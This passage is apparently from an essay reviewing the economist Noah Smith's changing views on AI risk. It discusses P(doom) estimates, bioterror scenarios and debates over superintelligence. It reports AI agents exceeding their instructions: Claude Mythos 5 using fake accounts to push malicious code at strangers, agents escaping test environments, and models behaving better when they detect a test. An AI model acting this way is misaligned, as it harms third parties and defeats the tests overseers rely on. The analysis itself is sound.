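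AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all responded to the warnings. AISI published its report a week after the incident and tightened its security and monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and announced in October that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

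Most of these changes restrict what a model can reach, and it is less clear whether the models themselves improved. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI tested it in a fully simulated version of such a challenge, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This is weak evidence about whether companies can learn from incidents when they have more time, because OpenAI had only about a month between AISI's first report and the release.

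Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also more often stated that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. This matters for Smith's argument because if models behave well mainly when they detect a test, people will see fewer warnings without being any safer.

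Smith was also wrong about what would warn people. He imagined chatbots openly telling people to do absurd things. The maintainer in the AISI incident instead faced accounts that seemed to belong to other people, and being suspicious of chatbots is little help to someone who doesn't know that one is involved.

### What still stands, and a current sceptic

Nothing in these results suggests that the models of early 2023 could have ended humanity. The long time horizons, the physics scores and the attacks on strangers all came later, from models with much more training and with harnesses that let them act. Smith's advice to protect dangerous weapons against human madness also still holds, because it never depended on what LLMs could do. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to killing large numbers of people.

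The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks this last point will continue to hold. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that making LLMs larger won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that models will solve this by programming better versions of themselves, which he describes as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the leading companies.

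Newport's main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Newport writes that millions of programmers use agents with few problems, but that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and failed to contain its agents properly. He blames negligence by a company obsessed with superintelligence, and argues that ordinary safety precautions would have prevented the attack.

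The AISI incident partly supports this diagnosis, since AISI had also removed restrictions and left internet access open. Careless testing explains how the agents reached real targets, but not why Mythos 5 attacked people when its own answers indicated that it would harm them. One of Newport's readers also pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had escaped their test environments, so the eccentric beliefs of two companies can't be the whole cause.

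Newport's dismissal of self-improvement is harder to defend than it was in 2023. Newsroom America describes a METR study from November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The company redacted much of the evidence, which Naam calls irresponsible. Faster progress would not by itself prove that LLMs lead to superintelligence, but it does mean models already help build their successors.

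Other readers argued that cyberattacks could become catastrophic. Large numbers of fast agents, they said, might exploit weaknesses in banks or communications before anyone could repair them, and most people would starve within months if electricity, water and telephones all failed. Newport's case against superintelligence doesn't refute this argument, because such an attack might not require superintelligence.

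## What Smith took back and what Smith kept

Smith became much more worried about AI in early 2026, but his opinion of superintelligence barely changed. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (15 December 2025), he says he is not very afraid that a superintelligence will destroy humanity, though he admits that no law of the universe rules this out. He compares asking what such a machine would do to ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills.

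Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build a superintelligence. Smith replies that nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and even video games might also destroy humanity, and that humans would still be hunter-gatherers if they had taken this attitude to agriculture. This is a good answer to people who want certainty before they allow a new technology, but a poor one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their title makes clear that they expect the disaster and don't merely consider it possible.

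Smith was calm because he expected a superintelligence to coexist peacefully with people. He defended this on the podcast *Doom Debates* against its host, Liron Shapira, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Smith put the chance of total extinction at 0.1%. Shapira dates the episode to December 2025, but the podcast feed lists it under 5 January 2026.

On 13 February 2026 Smith published a gloomier post, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, about humanity losing control of its destiny. Readers asked what had changed his mind. Within days he replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that part of the reason was his mood, since his rabbit had been ill. He had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually. At best, he thought, it would resemble the AIs of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which run civilisation and look after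 the humans. But he had also become much more afraid that AI would kill people, and most of the post explains why.

### The correction

Smith still thinks he was probably right about the LLMs of early 2023. He says his mistake was writing "LLMs" instead of "chatbots", because a chatbot is only an interface and the technology underneath can do much more than talk. He had overlooked that computer code is a language too, which he calls "a big miss". As a result, he did not foresee vibe-coding, in which a person asks for software in plain language and an AI writes it, with people reading little or none of the code. In his defence, he notes that vibe-coding required advances in training that had not yet been made.

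Changing "LLMs" to "chatbots" fixes less of the essay than Smith suggests. An essay about chatbots would have been right, but it would have done little to reassure readers worried about where the technology was going. His claim that nobody knew how to make LLMs autonomous was also about the technology itself, and engineers solved much of that problem within three years.

Smith also changed his mind about what people would do with LLMs, which matters more for his second argument. In 2023 he assumed that only very foolish people would connect an LLM to something dangerous. He now expects economic pressure to remove humans from any process where data is plentiful, computers can verify the results and nothing physical slows the work down. A reader had made nearly the same argument in a comment on the original essay.

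### Robots, starvation and viruses

Smith ranks three ways AI might destroy civilisation, and he considers an army of robots the least urgent. An AI that wanted to replace humans would first have to control its own reproduction, from mining and refining minerals to making chips, data centres and more robots. If it killed humans before then, it would lose the workers it depended on. Smith thinks robots are too primitive for this, and that AI also needs better long-term memory before it could survive alone. He wants some people to start preparing defences now, but he thinks there is time.

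He ranks starvation higher. Nearly all farm and food-processing machinery in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it soon. An AI could then stop the machines by sending a malicious update or wiping their programs, and people would begin to starve within weeks. He says he should have thought of this in 2023, because E. M. Forster had described something similar in his 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

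The danger would be greater if few people could still repair the software by hand. Smith cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI assistance. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier. The trial shows that people learn less when an AI does the work, but it falls far short of showing that a whole profession will forget its skills. A commenter on Noahpinion pointed out that schools still teach arithmetic decades after calculators replaced the clerks who added up columns of figures.

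Smith gives a different reason for not putting starvation first. No company has a monopoly on AI, so if one company's system sabotaged the tractors, people could probably ask another company's system to repair them. This would fail if the AIs colluded or the saboteur locked everyone else out.

Smith's greatest fear is an engineered virus. Killing people with viruses would not require a robot army or control of the food supply, and Covid showed how vulnerable humans are to a new disease. He imagines a near future in which AI designs viruses in simulation and robotic laboratories produce them. In his scenario, a terrorist who wants to end the human race jailbreaks an advanced model, getting it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The terrorist then has it design many deadly viruses and take over laboratories to make them.

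This terrorist doesn't need to know any biology because the agent does the work, so Smith's 2023 comparison of LLMs to search engines no longer holds.

### Whether AI could design such a virus

Smith says he is not an expert in biology. Claus Wilke is a computational biologist who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI for protein design. Belshaw quotes his reply at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that somebody might one day cause harm with an AI-designed organism, perhaps as much as a large bomb would, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades.

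His main reason is that viruses face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often. Ordinary seasonal flu infects the upper airways, so it passes easily between people. H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes the illness worse but limits its spread. Wilke says nobody has done the basic science needed to combine the two properties, and that an AI could not work it out without long and expensive experiments.

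Wilke also argues that the virus that would kill the most people in a pandemic would have a much lower fatality rate than people imagine. Covid killed millions but was mild enough for many others to dismiss, which helped it spread. He considers it close to the worst case, and civilisation survived it.

Smith has said that this kind of evidence would change his mind. He told Shapira he would lower his estimate, without changing any of his beliefs about AI, if someone showed him that such a virus would always be extremely hard to engineer. Wilke claims only that it will be hard for decades, but Smith was thinking about roughly the next twenty years.

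Smith and Wilke disagree most about experiments. According to the answer Smith got from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, AI speeds up research but does not replace laboratory testing "yet". Smith expects companies to automate the testing too, to become more competitive. But by his own rule, humans get pushed out where nothing physical slows the work, and growing and testing viruses is slow physical work. Wilke's objection therefore looks strong for the next few years, but weaker if laboratories can eventually run long series of experiments without people.

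Other specialists are more worried than Wilke. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that experts hotly debate how large the danger is. It quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's Covid response, as saying that only "a very small tweak" separates gene therapy research from making a virus much more harmful. He and Wilke may both be right, since Jha was not claiming that such a virus could end civilisation.

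The danger also depends on whom AI helps. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the average American mass shooter acts alone, with no particular expertise or resources. If AI mainly helps trained biologists, it adds capability to a small group that rarely wants to kill anyone, but if it lets untrained people do a biologist's work, there are vastly more possible attackers. One of Smith's readers argued that hardly anyone has a biology doctorate, a suitable laboratory and a wish to end humanity, and that AI removes the need for the first two. Another asked why someone so determined wouldn't simply get the doctorate.

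In the 2025 trial, LLMs gave novices little or no help in the laboratory, which suggests that the barrier was still high for ordinary people. Several readers added that defenders would also have AI, and far more money, to develop vaccines and treatments.

### Chatbot, genie and god

Shapira released a second interview with Smith, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, on 17 March 2026. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the interview, Smith said he expects AI to develop from a chatbot, which talks, into a genie and then into a god. A genie is extremely capable and can work alone for a long time, but it does what its owner wants. A god has stable aims of its own.

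Smith had previously thought only about "gods", AIs that choose their own goals. He had assumed that by the time AI could act alone for long periods, it would have started doing this, or at least misbehaving often enough to alarm people. The coding agents of early 2026 changed his mind because they pursued whatever goal a person gave them and rarely wavered. He now considers a "genie", an AI that does what a person asks, more dangerous than a god, because it would help the humans who want to kill.

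Smith described two main scenarios. In the more likely one, an angry teenager orders jailbroken agents to obtain deadly viruses and then spreads them in public places. In the other, an agent causes the disaster by misunderstanding an instruction.

Smith also expects the early stage of a technology to be the most dangerous. Industrial technology made the Second World War possible before societies learned to live with it more safely, and governments built enormous nuclear arsenals before they cut them back. Shapira doubted that AI would follow any such historical pattern. Smith agreed that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened, but still trusted history more than thought experiments.

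Because Smith fears what obedient agents could do, he becomes less worried when agents go rogue. One reason is that a disobedient agent might refuse a murderous order. He compared such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not treat it as an attack. His other reason is that small incidents alert companies and governments. He said the authorities began to watch fertiliser sales closely only after Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser to bomb a building in Oklahoma City.

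The comparison with Petrov works only if the agent disobeys to prevent harm. When Mythos 5 attacked strangers in July 2026, four months after the interview, it exceeded its instructions in a harmful way. An agent like that offers no protection against a murderer, and the same unreliability could lead to Smith's second scenario.

His point about warnings is better, and he has held it since 2023. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI did tighten their precautions after the incidents of that summer. An incident can make the world safer by frightening people, but it can also be evidence that the systems are worse than anyone thought. P(doom) should fall only if the first effect is larger, and Smith didn't consider the second.

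### Where the ten percent comes from

In the first interview, Smith put the chance of every human dying at 0.1%. His new estimate of about 10% also includes the collapse of civilisation, which he expects some people would survive. He said that his earlier figure for collapse "maybe would have been one percent or something", so the tenfold increase in the interview's title is correct only for collapse. Smith gave no new figure for extinction alone. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but Smith declined to commit to a figure because he didn't know whether survivors could rebuild.

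Almost all of the new risk comes from genies. Smith said his estimate for a godlike AI was still roughly where it had been. If that means a 1% chance of collapse from a god, and the chance from a genie is an independent 10%, the combined risk is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109, or about 11%

Smith was also unsure how to describe his change of mind. Asked what he would have said a year earlier, he first answered "probably about ten percent". He then said he would have given that figure if someone had told him what agents would be like. So his view changed partly because he had learned something about AI and partly because he had noticed a danger he could have considered before.

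Smith arrived at the number partly by questioning the leading chatbots. They started at 1.5%, and he "badgered" them up to 10% by raising one consideration after another, but could hardly get them any higher. He suspected that their training made them less likely to predict that AI would kill anyone. He may be right, but he pushed in only one direction. Chatbots often change their answers when a user persists, so their final answer may reflect his persistence as much as the strength of his arguments. It would have been fairer to press them equally hard for a lower number too.

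Smith also consulted a 2023 study of forecasters and saw the estimates cluster around zero and around 10%. He concluded that people should act as if the second group were right. This is sensible advice about precautions but not a way to estimate a probability. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would arrive at about 5%. The study also isn't entirely separate from the chatbots' answers, since the models may have learned from published forecasts like these.

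The figure is best understood as meaning that the risk no longer seems small to Smith. He says that 10% is high enough to justify drastic action and that the difference between his estimate and Shapira's 50% hardly affects which way policy should move. Other people's estimates rose as well. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, for example, raised an estimate that had been 3.38% just over a year earlier.

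### Whether greater intelligence brings peace

Smith remained optimistic about godlike AI. He observes that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expects the same of AI. He thinks that by the time an AI could control the whole physical economy, it would understand that cooperation is a better long-term bet than genocide. He also expects there to be many such AIs, with no single one in charge.

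Shapira doubts that an AI would make itself good if nobody had made it good. The usual argument for this view is that an AI able to rewrite its own goals would judge each possible change by the goals it already has, and by that standard, adopting different goals nearly always looks like a mistake. Greater intelligence would then make the AI better at achieving its goals but wouldn't make those goals kinder.

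Yudkowsky attacks the economic side of Smith's view in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He responds to the claim that a superintelligence could easily spare the sliver of the Sun's output that reaches Earth by comparing it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, about the same fraction. Arnault, he observes, says no. Offering to trade for the sunlight doesn't help much. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit, he won't pay that much when he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Likewise, humans could trade for their sunlight only if they offered something the AI couldn't get for less.

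Smith's evidence is about people, who have similar needs and usually gain more from trading with each other than from fighting. It may not apply where one side is far stronger and wants the other's land. Smith compares a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans, and the settlers' wealth and technology did not make them peaceful. His confidence is also hard to reconcile with his older view that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want. If that view is true, an estimate of 0.1% is as much a guess as Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

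### Credit for Yudkowsky

Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit, since he and others had said in 2023 that LLMs looked like progress towards agents. Smith said he now thought less of Yudkowsky. In his view, Yudkowsky and his followers had increased the danger by talking so relentlessly about superintelligence that it became harder to warn officials about anything else.

Whether Yudkowsky's campaign did harm is a separate question from whether his forecasts were good. A forecaster deserves credit when something happens that his view made more likely than the rival view did. Capable agents arrived quickly, which Smith had expected less than people who saw LLMs as a step toward more powerful AI. But the agents were mostly obedient, which fits Smith's genie better than the scheming superintelligence Yudkowsky fears. Yudkowsky therefore deserves some credit for the agents' quick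 arrival and little for their behavior, although he could reply that he never expected weak systems to reveal how strong ones will behave.

### How to warn policymakers

By March 2026 Smith believed that people were not scared enough, though a couple of years earlier he had thought their level of fear was about right. He and Shapira therefore both wanted people to be more scared, and their angriest exchange was about how to make that happen.

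Smith argued that governments never take drastic action against something that has never happened. People had warned for years that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, and officials did little until 11 September 2001. He thinks describing superintelligence more clearly only makes officials less likely to act, even if the description is true. He said people in Washington first ask him whether he is "with the Yudkowsky people". He advised deciding which policy would help, then working backwards to the warning most likely to produce it. He would start with bioterrorism using existing agents, and raise superintelligence only with people who already found that frightening.

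Shapira replied that good policy seemed out of reach as long as nearly everyone's P(doom) was much too low. He also said some officials do support the message of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, though not all of them will say so in public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees with Smith. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that the resulting backlash led to political gridlock. Smith went further and told Shapira that his and Yudkowsky's record on policy was "nil". Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois as part of a push to make AI developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators passed these laws before any AI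 catastrophe, so governments can act on a danger they have not yet experienced. But the laws are much milder than the drastic action Smith had in mind, and they don't show that warnings about superintelligence persuaded anyone.

Smith followed his own advice that year and discussed the risk of AI bioterrorism in an interview at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington, *What AI means for Anthropic, Washington and jobs*. He also used a bioweapon as an example in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post about Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. A Noahpinion commenter objected that an AI cannot make a virus without a laboratory, and that governments control nuclear weapons by restricting their physical production, since the information is already public.

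That objection is close to what Smith recommended in 2023, when he wanted to secure dangerous germs and weapons against human madness and leave AI alone. Stricter control of laboratories would help against his teenager even if no one can make a model impossible to jailbreak. It would not help with the danger another reader raised under the February post. An obedient AI would serve a dictator as readily as a terrorist, and someone who controlled enough of it could seize power without a laboratory.
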